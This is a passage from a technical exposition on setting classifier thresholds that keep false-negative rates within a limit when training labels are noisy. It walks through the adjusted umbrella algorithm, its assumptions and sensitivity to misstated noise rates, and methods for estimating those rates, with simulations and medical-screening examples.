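$$D(t)=M\bigl(\tilde S_D(t)-\tilde S_H(t)\bigr),\qquad M=\frac{1-m_0}{m_0-m_1}.$$

The developer can estimate both shares by counting cases in the noisy data, so the only outside information needed is $M$. A lemma in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) implies that the group labelled diseased has the same distribution as a mixture of truly diseased people and people labelled healthy. If people labelled healthy make up a share $\rho$ of the mixture, then $\rho=(1-m_0)/(1-m_1)$, and $M$ is the odds $\rho/(1-\rho)$.

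In the earlier example of two bell curves with a label purity of 85%, the threshold that truly misses 5% of the diseased appears to miss 13.8%. Suppose 15% of the people labelled healthy are diseased, so $M=0.15/0.70=0.21$. At this threshold the classifier flags 86.2% of the cases labelled diseased and 45.0% of those labelled healthy. Multiplying the difference of 41.2 percentage points by $M$ gives 8.8 points, the gap between the apparent miss rate of 13.8% and the true rate of 5%.

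### The algorithm step by step

The steps below again assume that high scores point to disease.

1. Split the cases labelled diseased at random into three equal parts, and those labelled healthy into two.
2. Train the score on the first part of each group.
3. Apply the score to the second part of the cases labelled diseased. Sort the $n$ results from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$. These are the candidate thresholds.
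4. For each rank $r$, find the value $\alpha_r$ that solves
$$\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{j}\alpha_r^{\,j}(1-\alpha_r)^{n-j}=\delta .$$
This is an upper confidence limit on the measured FNR at $s_{(r)}$.
5. Use the last part of each group to estimate the gap $\hat D(s_{(r)})$ from the formula above. Replace any negative estimate with zero.
6. Take the largest $r$ for which $\alpha_r-\hat D(s_{(r)})\le\alpha$, and flag every new case whose score is at least $s_{(r)}$.

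With $M=0$, the last step selects the same rank as the ordinary umbrella algorithm. Because the estimated gap is never negative, the correction can raise the threshold but not lower it. The extra split increases the amount of data needed. A 5% limit with a 5% tolerance still requires 59 cases in the second part, so three equal parts require 177 cases labelled diseased. Yao and colleagues used equal parts for simplicity and did not look for the best division.

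Suppose there are 500 candidate thresholds in the bell-curve example, and the limit and tolerance are both 5%. The ordinary algorithm allows 16 apparent misses, which typically leads to an FPR of about 79%. The adjusted algorithm allows about 50, which lowers the FPR to about 47%. At that threshold, the upper limit on the measured FNR is about 12.5%, and subtracting the gap of about 7.5 points leaves 5%, which just meets the limit. The true FNR is about 2.7%, which is below 5% because step 4 allows for an unlucky sample.

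### The guarantee and its assumptions

The theorem of Yao and colleagues rests on four assumptions:

- The noise is class-conditional, with $m_0>m_1$.
- The second part of the cases labelled diseased meets the usual minimum size.
- The score is better than chance at every threshold, except with a probability $\delta_1$ that vanishes as the training data grow.
- Except with a similar vanishing probability $\delta_2$, the scores in both labelled groups have densities no higher than some constant $C$, and the density for the cases labelled diseased stays above a constant $c>0$ wherever these scores occur.

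The proof also requires a small safety margin $\varepsilon$, so that step 6 accepts a rank only if $\alpha_r-\hat D(s_{(r)})\le\alpha-\varepsilon$. If $n_D$ and $n_H$ are the numbers of cases used to estimate the two flagged shares, then

$$P(\mathrm{FNR}>\alpha)\le\delta+\delta_1+\delta_2+2e^{-\frac{nc^2\varepsilon^2}{8M^2C^2}}+2e^{-\frac{n_D\varepsilon^2}{8M^2}}+2e^{-\frac{n_H\varepsilon^2}{8M^2}} .$$

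Unlike the bound for correct labels, this one exceeds $\delta$, by terms that shrink as the data grow. In practice, nobody knows $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$, $c$ or $C$.

The exponential terms also shrink slowly when $M$ is large. With a margin of one percentage point, bringing each of the last two terms down to 1% takes about 1,300 cases per group at $M=0.056$, the value in the paper's main simulation. For the X-ray readers in the earlier examples, it takes about 23,000 cases per group in the clinic, where $M$ is 0.23, and 2.6 million in the community, where $M$ is 2.5. Bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic, so the algorithm may need far fewer cases.

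Yao and colleagues recommend setting $\varepsilon$ to zero in practice. The theorem then gives no guarantee, because each exponential term equals 2 and the bound exceeds 1. They found almost the same results with $\varepsilon=0.0001$, but that margin is still too small for the theorem to give a useful guarantee at their sample sizes. Normally distributed scores also violate the last assumption, since their density falls towards zero in the tails. The evidence for the algorithm as used in practice therefore comes from experiments.

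### Understating the noise is safe, overstating it is not

Few developers know $m_0$ and $m_1$ exactly. Yao and colleagues let an expert supply bounds instead, $m_0^\#\ge m_0$ and $m_1^\#\le m_1$, which amounts to assuming the labels are cleaner than they are. These bounds make $M$ too small, so the algorithm subtracts too little and stops at a lower threshold than it would with the true rates. The guarantee still holds, and the threshold is never lower than the one the ordinary algorithm would choose from the same candidates.

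An expert may try to be careful by assuming the worst about the labels, which makes $M$ too large. The algorithm then counts some real missed cases as mislabelled healthy people.

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of overestimating and underestimating the noise in their simulation with normally distributed features, where 5% of the labels in each group were wrong and the limit and tolerance were both 10%. They ran the algorithm with assumed error shares of 7%, 5% and 3% in both groups and compared it with the ordinary umbrella algorithm. Each cell shows the violation rate over 1,000 runs, followed by the average FPR.

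| Cases with each label | 7% assumed (too high) | 5% assumed (true) | 3% assumed (too low) | Noise ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.6%, 28.7% | 7.8%, 33.3% | 5.5%, 37.3% | 0.3%, 40.3% |
| 500 | 21.8%, 21.5% | 9.0%, 24.9% | 3.8%, 28.5% | 0.1%, 30.7% |
| 1,000 | 32.4%, 18.9% | 10.5%, 21.8% | 1.2%, 25.0% | 0%, 28.7% |
| 2,000 | 46.2%, 17.4% | 8.7%, 20.1% | 0.5%, 23.0% | 0%, 26.8% |

With the true noise rates, the violation rate stayed near the tolerance. Understating the noise still achieved up to about half of the possible reduction in false alarms.

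More data made the results with an overstated $M$ worse, so a developer can't protect against this error by collecting more noisy labels. In small samples, the allowance for bad luck in step 4 offsets much of the error in $M$, but the allowance shrinks as the sample grows. With unlimited data, the overstated values would lead to a true FNR of 11.7%, so almost every run would exceed the 10% limit. The understated values would lead to 8.5%, and ignoring the noise would lead to 6.5%.

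Only $M$ matters, so errors in the two inputs can cancel. A purity that is slightly too low does no harm if $m_1^\#$ is low enough to keep $M$ at or below its true value. But an unbiased estimate of $M$ is too high about half the time, so good estimates of the noise rates are not safe inputs by themselves.

### Further simulations and real data

The correction also worked at other noise levels and with other distributions. With the same normally distributed features but 10% wrong labels in each group, and with the limit and tolerance both set to 5%, violation rates were between 3.3% and 4.9%. At 2,000 cases per label, the FPR was 37%, compared with 65% for the ordinary algorithm. The gain was much smaller with 200 cases per label, because the three-way split leaves only about 67 cases for setting the threshold. With 5% wrong labels and that amount of data, the FPR was 69% with the correction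 and 71% without it.

Yao and colleagues also tried two less convenient distributions, one with features spread evenly within two overlapping circles and one with features drawn from heavy-tailed t-distributions. Both tests used 5% wrong labels and set the limit and the tolerance at 10% each. Violation rates ranged from 6.8% to 9.3%. At 2,000 cases per label, the correction lowered the FPR from 14% to 10% for the circles and from 40% to 31% for the heavy tails.

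Zhang and colleagues independently repeated simulations of this kind, with 500 runs per setting and 1,000 to 5,000 cases per label. With the true noise rates, they found violation rates of 3.6% to 7.4% for a 5% tolerance and 7.4% to 11.8% for a 10% tolerance. Most of this spread is to be expected from chance in 500 runs.

They also conclude that loose bounds on the noise can be as bad as ignoring it, but their experiment doesn't test this properly. Their printed formula sets $m_0^\#$ to the larger of 1 and $m_0+\delta/3$, and $m_1^\#$ to the smaller of 0 and $m_1-\delta/3$. For every noise level in their simulations, this gives 1 and 0, which means no correction. Their results are consistent with this. In one setting, the "bounded" version had an FPR of 56.7%, slightly worse than the ordinary algorithm's 53.4%, as expected if it gave up data for a correction it didn't make. The table above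 shows that moderately loose bounds can help, though very loose ones would bring little benefit.

The spam experiment, which sets a 10% limit on the share of legitimate emails rejected, gives similar results on real features. Each training set had 921 emails. Cells show the violation rate over 1,000 runs, then the average share of spam let through.

| Training method | 7% assumed (too high) | 5% assumed (true) | 3% assumed (too low) | Noise ignored |
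|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | 23.1%, 16.5% | 8.2%, 20.5% | 2.8%, 25.4% | 0%, 27.2% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 22.3%, 21.3% | 9.6%, 22.6% | 2.3%, 31.4% | 0%, 31.4% |
| Support vector machine | 22.0%, 13.8% | 9.3%, 18.3% | 2.6%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 21.8% |
| Random forest | 23.8%, 10.2% | 8.0%, 12.0% | 1.9%, 14.3% | 0%, 15.2% |

Overstating the noise more than doubled the accepted violation rate for every training method. The choice of method mattered at least as much as the noise correction. A random forest with no correction let through less spam than any of the other three methods did when corrected with the true noise rates.

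Yao and colleagues also divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into vehicles (cars and trucks) and everything else, and set a limit of 10% on the share of vehicles the classifier could miss. They trained a neural network on 12,000 photographs after mislabelling 21% of the vehicles and 1% of the other images, and evaluated it on the remaining 48,000. The classifier exceeded the limit in 9.9% of 1,000 runs, and the average FPR was 15.0%. They used only the true noise rates, so this result doesn't show how well the algorithm works on images when the bounds are wrong.

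In all of these experiments, the researchers added the wrong labels themselves, at random within each class. If a labeller misses the same cases as the classifier, the correction can make the classifier break a limit it would otherwise have met. In the earlier example with obvious and subtle disease, the labeller also called 90 ordinary healthy people diseased. The measured FNR was then 12.2% and the true FNR 9.6%. If the disease is rare, so that $m_1$ is close to zero, the correct purity gives $M=0.107$. The classifier flags 87.8% of the cases labelled diseased and about 10% of those labelled healthy, so the estimated gap is 8.3 points. The algorithm would therefore estimate the FNR at 3.8% and accept the threshold under a 5% limit. Without the correction, a developer would have seen 12.2% and lowered the threshold.

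### Rare diseases make the correction fragile

The labels in the experiments were cleaner than is typical in screening. With 5% wrong labels in each group, $M$ is 0.056, and with 10% it is 0.125. For rarer diseases, $M$ can be much larger and harder to estimate.

This is easier to see if $M$ is written in terms of $b$, the probability that a healthy person gets the label "diseased", and $q$, the share of all people with that label. Bayes' rule gives

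$$1-m_0=\frac{(1-\pi)\,b}{q},\qquad m_0-m_1=\frac{(1-\pi)(q-b)}{q(1-q)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people who are truly diseased. The unknown $\pi$ cancels in the ratio, leaving

$$M=\frac{b\,(1-q)}{q-b}.$$

The rate at which the labeller misses diseased people also cancels. A developer can count $q$ in the data, so only $b$ is unknown, and any value at or below the true $b$ is safe. The count must come from the population to which $b$ applies, not from a dataset rebalanced to contain equal numbers of each label.

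When a disease is rare, most "diseased" labels can be false. Then $q$ is only slightly larger than $b$, which makes the denominator small, so a small error in either changes $M$ a great deal. Suppose 2% of people are labelled diseased and the true $b$ is 1%. The next table shows what the algorithm would do with various assumed values of $b$. It assumes unlimited data, a 5% limit, bell-curve scores with means two standard deviations apart for diseased and healthy people, and a labeller who misses no diseased people.

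| Assumed $b$ | $M$ | True FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 0.8% | 0.65 | 0.5% | 72% |
| 1.0% (true value) | 0.98 | 5.0% | 36% |
| 1.2% | 1.47 | 22% | 11% |

Overstating $b$ by 0.2 percentage points more than quadruples the FNR, while understating it by the same amount doubles the FPR. Chance variation in $q$ has a similar effect. A sample of 10,000 people would contain about 200 with a "diseased" label, give or take 14. If it contained 186, the developer would calculate an $M$ of 1.14 even if it used the correct value of $b$.

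A large $M$ also multiplies the random error in the two flagged shares, and step 4 makes no allowance for this error. A normal approximation shows how much it matters when $\varepsilon$ is zero and cases labelled healthy are plentiful. In large samples, the violation rate with the exact noise rates is then about

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_\delta}{\sqrt{1+M^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $z_\delta$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. For a 5% tolerance, this is 5.5% in the clinic, where $M$ is 0.23, but 27% in the community, where it is 2.5. The violation rates near the tolerance in the published experiments therefore don't carry over to rare diseases, even for a developer who knows the noise exactly. Such a developer would need a safety margin that reflects the error in $\hat D$.

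### Where bounds could come from

Yao and colleagues rely on domain experts to supply the bounds and leave data-driven understatements to future work. Zhang and colleagues object that experts rarely have such information. General evidence that labels are unreliable doesn't help much. For instance, Yao and colleagues cite a survey in which half of more than 6,000 physicians reported encountering diagnostic errors at least once a month. This makes it likely that medical labels contain errors, but it gives no lower bound on $b$ for a particular dataset.

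An audit can provide a bound. Suppose a developer re-tests 200 people chosen at random from those labelled diseased in the clinic and finds that 37 are healthy. With 95% confidence, at least 14% of everyone in that group is healthy. Setting $m_1^\#$ to zero, its lowest possible value, gives $M^\#=0.14/0.86=0.16$, compared with a true value of 0.23. The audit bound has a 5% chance of failing, which adds to the algorithm's own tolerance.

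However, the same audit produces 163 verified cases of disease. If noise is class-conditional, as the adjusted algorithm assumes, these cases are a fair sample of all diseased people. The developer could therefore train the score on other data and run the ordinary umbrella algorithm on the verified cases. It would allow 3 misses among them, for an average FNR of 2.4%. With bell-curve scores, $M^\#=0.16$ and unlimited noisy data, the adjusted algorithm would also have an FNR of about 2.4%. The ordinary algorithm is simpler, does as well here and has an exact finite-sample guarantee. The adjusted algorithm is more useful when the developer has a bound on the noise but not the verified cases behind it.

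That can happen when the bound comes from a study of the same readers elsewhere. The rate $b$ is one minus the readers' specificity, so an upper confidence limit on specificity gives a lower limit on $b$. The developer can count $q$ locally. The readers must behave the same way in both places. A hospital study might err in the unsafe direction by overstating $b$ for a community programme, because hospital patients without TB are more likely to have scars or other lung diseases that resemble it.

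The noise may also be known by design, as when a data owner randomly changes some labels to protect privacy and publishes the probabilities. Those probabilities give exact rates for the added noise, but not for errors already in the labels.

A bound that is safe for this algorithm may not be safe for another method. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) covers prediction sets, which list the classes that remain plausible for a case. For one simple noise model, its method needs only an upper bound on the noise, although tighter bounds tend to give more informative sets. A developer who takes a "conservative" noise rate from a published study needs to check whether the researchers meant a value that is too high or too low.

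A developer cannot get the lower bound from the noisy labels alone. Any noisy dataset could also have arisen from correct labels if the two classes overlap more than the developer thought, in which case $M$ is zero. To show that some labels are wrong, the developer needs outside evidence or an assumption about what the true classes look like.

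## Estimating the noise rates from the noisy data alone

A developer who has neither an audit nor an outside bound on the noise may try to estimate the noise rates from the noisy labels. The adjusted umbrella algorithm needs only one number, $M$, which depends on the share of cases labelled diseased and on $b$, the probability that a healthy person gets that label. The developer can count the share but must estimate $b$. Several methods do this, but each relies on an assumption about what the true classes look like. When the assumption fails, they overstate $b$, which is the direction of error that breaks a false-negative limit.

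### Different noise rates can produce identical data

Suppose a chest X-ray shows either a shadow or nothing, and the software flags everyone with a shadow. Of the people labelled diseased, 78% have a shadow. Of those labelled healthy, 10% do, and for simplicity all of these labels are right. At least three explanations fit:

| | Noisy labels | Less noisy labels | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
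| Label purity $m_0$ | 75.6% | 80% | 100% |
| Diseased people with a shadow | 100% | 95% | 78% |
| Healthy people with a shadow | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cases labelled diseased with a shadow | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| True FNR of the software | 0% | 5% | 22% |

The developer sees the same data in all three columns, so more data won't help distinguish them. Any purity between 75.6% and 100% fits the data equally well, and the true FNR could be anything from 0% to 22%.

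Zhang and colleagues give a general version of this argument. Restated in terms of label purity, it starts from the true distributions $P_D$ and $P_H$ and mixes some healthy people into the diseased group, $P_D'=(1-\varepsilon)P_D+\varepsilon P_H$. The cases labelled diseased then have the distribution

$$\tilde P_D=m_0P_D+(1-m_0)P_H=\frac{m_0}{1-\varepsilon}\,P_D'+\left(1-\frac{m_0}{1-\varepsilon}\right)P_H ,$$

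and the same substitution works for the cases labelled healthy, with $m_1$ in place of $m_0$. A dataset with purity $m_0$ and disease distribution $P_D$ is therefore identical to one with the higher purity $m_0/(1-\varepsilon)$ and disease distribution $P_D'$, for any $\varepsilon$ up to $1-m_0$. (The printed example uses the flip rates as mixture weights, which is correct only when the two rates are equal.)

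### Assumptions that single out one explanation

The usual remedy is to assume that some cases, called anchor points, belong to one class with certainty. A diseased anchor would be an X-ray that only a person with TB could have, and a healthy anchor would be an X-ray that rules TB out. In the example above, a clear X-ray is a healthy anchor only in the first column, where every diseased person has a shadow.

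*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* uses a condition called irreducibility. The disease distribution is irreducible if no fixed share of diseased people looks exactly like a random sample of healthy people. Mutual irreducibility requires this in both directions. The condition is weaker than requiring a perfect anchor because cases that come arbitrarily close to being one are enough.

Whether irreducibility holds can depend on details that nobody can check from noisy labels. According to *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013), it holds for two bell curves with different means if the healthy scores are at least as spread out as the diseased ones. But diseased people often vary more than healthy people, since disease can be mild or severe. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for healthy scores and 1.5 for diseased scores, and the means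 are 2 apart. The diseased curve then contains a copy of the healthy curve with a weight of 13.5%. Even if every label were right, a method that assumes irreducibility would estimate that 13.5% of the "diseased" group were mislabelled healthy people. A threshold set to miss 5% of cases under that estimate would really miss about 12.5%. With means 3 apart, the share wrongly treated as mislabelled falls to 1.8%.

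Disease invisible on the X-ray causes the same error. Suppose 10% of people with TB have X-rays that no software can distinguish from healthy ones, and all labels are right. A method that assumes irreducibility will treat those 10% as labelling errors. If the software misses 5% of the visible cases and flags 30% of healthy people, the estimated FNR is 5%, but the true FNR is 11.5%.

Most methods also assume diagonal dominance, although papers define it differently. Let $a$ be the probability that a diseased person gets the label "healthy", and $b$ the probability that a healthy person gets the label "diseased". For two classes, one definition requires $a+b<1$, and the other requires both $a$ and $b$ to be below one half. In a clinic, either definition means that the readers do better than chance. The assumption rules out swapped labels, but it doesn't help to choose between the columns of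 the table, because they all satisfy it.

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* also proves that exactly one explanation of any noisy dataset satisfies both $a+b<1$ and mutual irreducibility. That explanation has the most label noise, measured by $(1-m_0)+m_1$, and the greatest separation between the true classes. The paper calls this "maximal denoising". For a developer with a false-negative limit, this explanation is the least cautious choice, because every other explanation implies a smaller $M$ and a lower threshold.

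The paper still gives a reason to choose the irreducible explanation. The rule that chooses it is the only one that works for every pair of noisy distributions, treats the two classes alike, responds smoothly to changes in the noise rates, and can recover any pair it classifies as clean after someone adds a little noise. A developer can use a different rule by assuming a particular family of distributions, but that rule will not work for every dataset.

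### Estimating the largest possible share of mislabelled people

The previous section showed that $M=\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of the group labelled diseased that looks like a sample of people labelled healthy. Estimating such a share is called mixture proportion estimation. It relies on finding a kind of case that is common among people labelled healthy and rare among people labelled diseased. Suppose 40% of the first group and 8% of the second have especially clear X-rays. If a share $\rho$ of the second group resembles the first, then people in that share with clear X-rays make up $0.4\rho$ of the second group. This can't exceed 8%, so $\rho$ is at most 20%.

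The lowest such ratio over all possible groups of X-rays is the largest $\rho$ that fits the data, and under irreducibility it is the true $\rho$. With finite data, the estimator in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* adds an allowance for chance to each ratio's numerator and subtracts an allowance from its denominator. The result is therefore, with high probability, an upper bound on $\rho$, but a developer needs a lower bound to correct a threshold safely.

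The allowances are also very large. Even if we consider only groups below some value of a single score, 1,000 cases with each label require an allowance of about 36 percentage points on each share. The estimate converges to the largest possible $\rho$ as the data grow, but Blanchard and colleagues had already proved that no estimator can do so at a guaranteed rate for all distributions. If healthy anchors make up a positive share of cases, the error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) obtains a similar rate under a more general condition than irreducibility, by applying an ordinary estimator to a modified sample and multiplying the result by a second estimated quantity.

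### Reading the rates off anchor points

Most work on neural networks uses anchor points more directly. Liu and Tao proposed the method for two classes, and Patrini and colleagues used it for the loss corrections described earlier. It follows from the formula $r(x)=b+(1-a-b)\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the true probability of disease and $r(x)$ the probability of a "diseased" label:

1. Train a model on the noisy labels to estimate $r(x)$ for every case.
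2. Take the case with the highest estimate as the diseased anchor and the one with the lowest as the healthy anchor.
3. At the diseased anchor, $p(x)=1$ and so $r(x)=1-a$. At the healthy anchor, $p(x)=0$ and so $r(x)=b$. Read off $a$ and $b$.

If the healthiest-looking case still has some chance of disease, the method overstates $b$. The same applies to groups. When a developer selects a group $A$ by its features, the share of the group labelled diseased is

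$$b+(1-a-b)\,P(\text{diseased}\mid A),$$

which can never be below $b$. Searching for a purer group brings the answer closer to $b$, but always from above.

Even slightly impure anchors can push the miss rate well above its limit. For the X-ray readers in the earlier examples, $a$ is 20% and $b$ is 2%. If their healthy anchors have a 1% chance of disease, the method estimates $b$ as 2.78%. In the clinic where 10% of people are diseased, this raises $M$ from 0.23 to 0.36. With unlimited data and the usual bell-curve scores, a threshold meant to miss 5% of cases would miss about 11.7%.

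Errors in the estimated probabilities can instead cause the noise to be underestimated. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) shows that neural networks trained on noisy labels tend to give probabilities too close to 0 and 1. The lowest estimate of $r(x)$ can then fall below the true $b$. The two errors may partly cancel, but the developer cannot tell which is larger.

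One way to avoid extreme estimates is to use a high percentile, such as the 97th, instead of the maximum. But *Dual T* (2020) points out that choosing the percentile requires clean data or prior knowledge.

### Successors to the anchor-point method

*Dual T* tries to reduce the error by estimating the transition matrix as the product of two matrices. The first contains the network's predicted probabilities at the anchor points. The second records how often cases predicted as each class carry each noisy label, which the developer can count. This assumes that, given the network's predicted label, the noisy label does not depend on the true class.

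In experiments, *Dual T* usually had smaller errors than the anchor-point method, except with small samples on CIFAR-100. It also improved the classifiers trained with the estimated matrix. In one test on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, 45% of the labels in each class were changed to one other class. Forward correction had 82.5% accuracy with the anchor-point method and 91.9% with *Dual T*. But the label shares it counts still include some diseased people whom the network predicts to be healthy, so impurity still pushes the estimate of $b$ upwards.

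Two methods from 2021 don't explicitly search for anchor points. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama train the classifier and the matrix together. Many pairs of classifier and matrix fit the noisy labels equally well, so their method also rewards predicted probabilities that differ as much as possible between cases. The estimates converge to the truth if the data contain anchor points, even though the method never identifies them. Volume minimisation chooses the matrix with the smallest determinant that still fits the noisy labels. For two classes, the determinant is $1-a-b$, so this method too chooses the noisiest explanation, the one with the largest $a+b$.

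### Selecting a group instead of a single case

de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, replace the single anchor with a group. Selective classification normally lets a classifier decline to decide on difficult cases. Here a selection rule accepts only cases that it is confident belong to one class, and the labels of those cases give the noise rates. To estimate $b$, the first version of the algorithm works as follows:

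1. Split the noisy cases at random into two halves.
2. Train a score on the first half to separate cases labelled healthy from the rest.
3. Sort the second half from the most to the least healthy-looking.
4. For each group size from a chosen minimum $N_+$ upwards, compute the share of the top cases labelled healthy.
5. Accept the group in which this share is highest. The share of the accepted cases labelled diseased is the estimate of $b$.

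Running the same steps with the classes exchanged gives $a$. With more than two classes, each run produces one column of the transition matrix.

The second version trains a series of classifiers to accept or reject cases. Accepting a case with the wrong noisy label adds 1 to the loss, and rejecting any case adds $c$. The developer tries a grid of values for $c$ and, among the classifiers that accept at least $N_+$ cases, keeps the one whose accepted cases most often have the right label.

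A very small $N_+$ gives erratic estimates. As $N_+$ grows, the share of the group with the right label usually settles on a plateau near its true value, then falls as people from other classes enter the group. De Juan and colleagues recommend the largest $N_+$ on the plateau. The plateau is shorter and noisier in small datasets, and it also depends on how well the score ranks cases.

### The error bound

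For class $j$, suppose the developer has chosen the selection rule on separate data, and it accepts $k$ cases. With probability at least $1-\delta'$, every entry in column $j$ of the estimated matrix is within

$$C_T\,(R_\gamma+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}})+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta')}{k}}$$

of its true value, where $K$ is the number of classes. The first term is the bias. $R_\gamma$ is the smallest share of people from other classes in any group that makes up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population, so it measures how close the data come to having anchors. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the extra share of wrong noisy labels in the chosen group, compared with the best possible group of that size. For two classes, the multiplier $C_T$ is $2/(1-a-b)$, or 2.6 for the X-ray readers.

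The second term covers random error and shrinks as the number of accepted cases grows. A smaller $\gamma$ allows a purer group but leaves fewer cases. If impurity falls in proportion to $\gamma$, the total error under the best choice of $\gamma$ shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$ for a dataset of size $n$. If no anchors exist, some of the bias remains however large $n$ is.

De Juan and colleagues derive a similar bound for the anchor-point method, but its second term is the error in $r(x)$ at a single point. In the worst case, this error shrinks as $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $s$ measures how smooth $r(x)$ is. With 10 features and $s=2$, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. The main advantage of the new method is that it uses group averages, whose random error can be halved with four times as much data.

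The bounds for the complete algorithms are weaker because the developer also uses the second half of the data to choose the group. The first version's random-error term exceeds 1 for groups of fewer than about 17,000 cases, which makes the bound uninformative for them. Both bounds also divide a training error by $\gamma$. If the group makes up 1% of cases, an excess loss of 0.1 percentage points in the second version becomes 10 points before multiplication by $C_T$.

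### The estimator in experiments

De Juan and colleagues added class-conditional noise to four datasets: CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and tables of measurements from printed letters and satellite images. In one setting, 20% of labels were wrong, spread evenly over the other classes, and in the other, 45% were wrong and all went to one class. The next table gives the average absolute error over all entries of the matrix, in percentage points.

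| Dataset | 20% noise: anchor point | 20%: first version | 20%: second version | 45% noise: anchor point | 45%: first version | 45%: second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Letters | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Satellite | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The gain was largest for the letters, but the anchor-point method did slightly better on the satellite images at 45% noise. A weak classifier also made the results worse. With logistic regression instead of a random forest on the satellite images, both versions had errors of 7 to 9 points even at 20% noise.

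In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the anchor-point method's error grew as the number of features increased from 100 to 1,000, while the errors of the new methods hardly changed.

The estimates are less precise for setting a threshold than these averages suggest. Each column for CIFAR-10 has 10 entries, so an average error of 0.6 points per entry adds up to about 6 points per column, and as many as 3 of those points could be in the probability of a correct label. None of the datasets had two classes, and the experiments did not test whether a classifier kept a false-negative limit.

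### How precise the estimate would have to be

With 1,000 accepted cases, two classes and 95% confidence, the random-error term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/0.05)}{1000}}\approx 0.086,$$

or 8.6 percentage points, before adding any bias. At the group size used in the experiments, $N_+=n/200$, a minimum group of 1,000 corresponds to a dataset of 200,000. In the clinic, the true $b$ is 2%, and 9.8% of people are labelled diseased. The bound therefore can't rule out that $b$ is as high as the share labelled diseased, in which case the labels would contain no information.

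A threshold correction needs much more precision. Overstating $b$ by 2 points pushed violations well above the tolerance in the simulations described earlier. Reducing the random-error term to 2 points takes about 18,400 accepted cases. In the rare-disease example, an error of 0.2 points had a similar effect, and reaching that precision would take 1.8 million accepted cases.

The bound is pessimistic when $b$ is small. If 2% of 1,000 accepted cases are labelled diseased, the standard error is only 0.44 percentage points, and the exact binomial 95% lower limit is about 1.3%. But this limit is for the share of the accepted group labelled diseased, which differs from $b$ because the group includes some diseased people. Their contribution cannot be determined from any count of noisy labels.

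De Juan and colleagues warn that their method may struggle with rare classes. This matters less in screening, because the threshold correction needs only $b$, which the developer estimates from healthy-looking people, and a screening programme has plenty of them.

### What happened when estimated rates set the threshold

Yao and colleagues tested Liu and Tao's estimates as inputs to the adjusted umbrella algorithm, using the overlapping circles and the normally distributed features from the previous section. They also drew artificial estimates of $m_0$ and $m_1$ from bell curves centred on the true values, with variance $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of cases with each label. The artificial estimates are unbiased and consistent, meaning they converge to the true values as $N$ grows.

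The table shows violation rates over 1,000 runs when 5% of labels in each group were wrong. The tolerance equals the limit in every column.

| Cases with each label | Circles, 5% limit | Circles, 10% limit | Normal, 5% limit | Normal, 10% limit | Normal, 10% limit, unbiased estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.7% | 13.1% | 43.0% | 53.0% | 19.3% |
| 500 | 8.4% | 13.4% | 69.4% | 75.8% | 20.8% |
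| 1,000 | 46.3% | 49.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| 2,000 | 66.5% | 69.5% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 20.3% |

With 10% wrong labels and 2,000 cases per label, Liu and Tao's estimates led to violation rates of 19% to 21% for the circles and 79% to 82% for the normal features. The algorithm stayed near its tolerance with the true noise rates, so the estimates must usually have overstated $M$. The lack of exact anchors in the normal features may explain part of the overstatement, but the estimates also failed for the circles, which have exact anchors because much of each circle lies outside the other.

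The classifiers also raised fewer false alarms than they should have. For the circles with a 10% limit and 2,000 cases, the average FPR was 7.3%, compared with 10.1% when the algorithm used the true noise rates.

### Why consistency is not enough

The unbiased estimates did better, but their violation rate stayed at about twice the tolerance however much data there was. The adjusted algorithm allows for chance error in the measured FNR. In this simulation, that error has a standard deviation of about $0.59/\sqrt N$, and for a 10% tolerance the allowance is 1.28 times that standard deviation. The error in $M$ adds a second, independent error of about $0.77/\sqrt N$, which the algorithm does not allow for. The combined standard deviation is $0.97/\sqrt N$, so the total error exceeds the allowance in about 22% of runs. This rate does not depend on $N$, which cancels out, and it is close to the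 observed rates of 19% to 21%.

An estimator that converges too slowly violates the limit more often as data accumulate. If it overstates $b$ by an amount that shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, while the allowance shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, the overstatement eventually exceeds the allowance. The violation rate then rises towards 100% even though the estimate converges to the true $b$. The rising rates in the table fit this pattern.

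### Estimates that are deliberately too low

A developer could lower an estimate on purpose, which would be easy for the artificial estimates because their error is known. With 2,000 cases per label, lowering the working limit from 10% to 8.9%, a safety margin of about 1.1 percentage points, would bring the violation rate back to about 10%. With 200 cases per label, the margin would be about 3.4 points.

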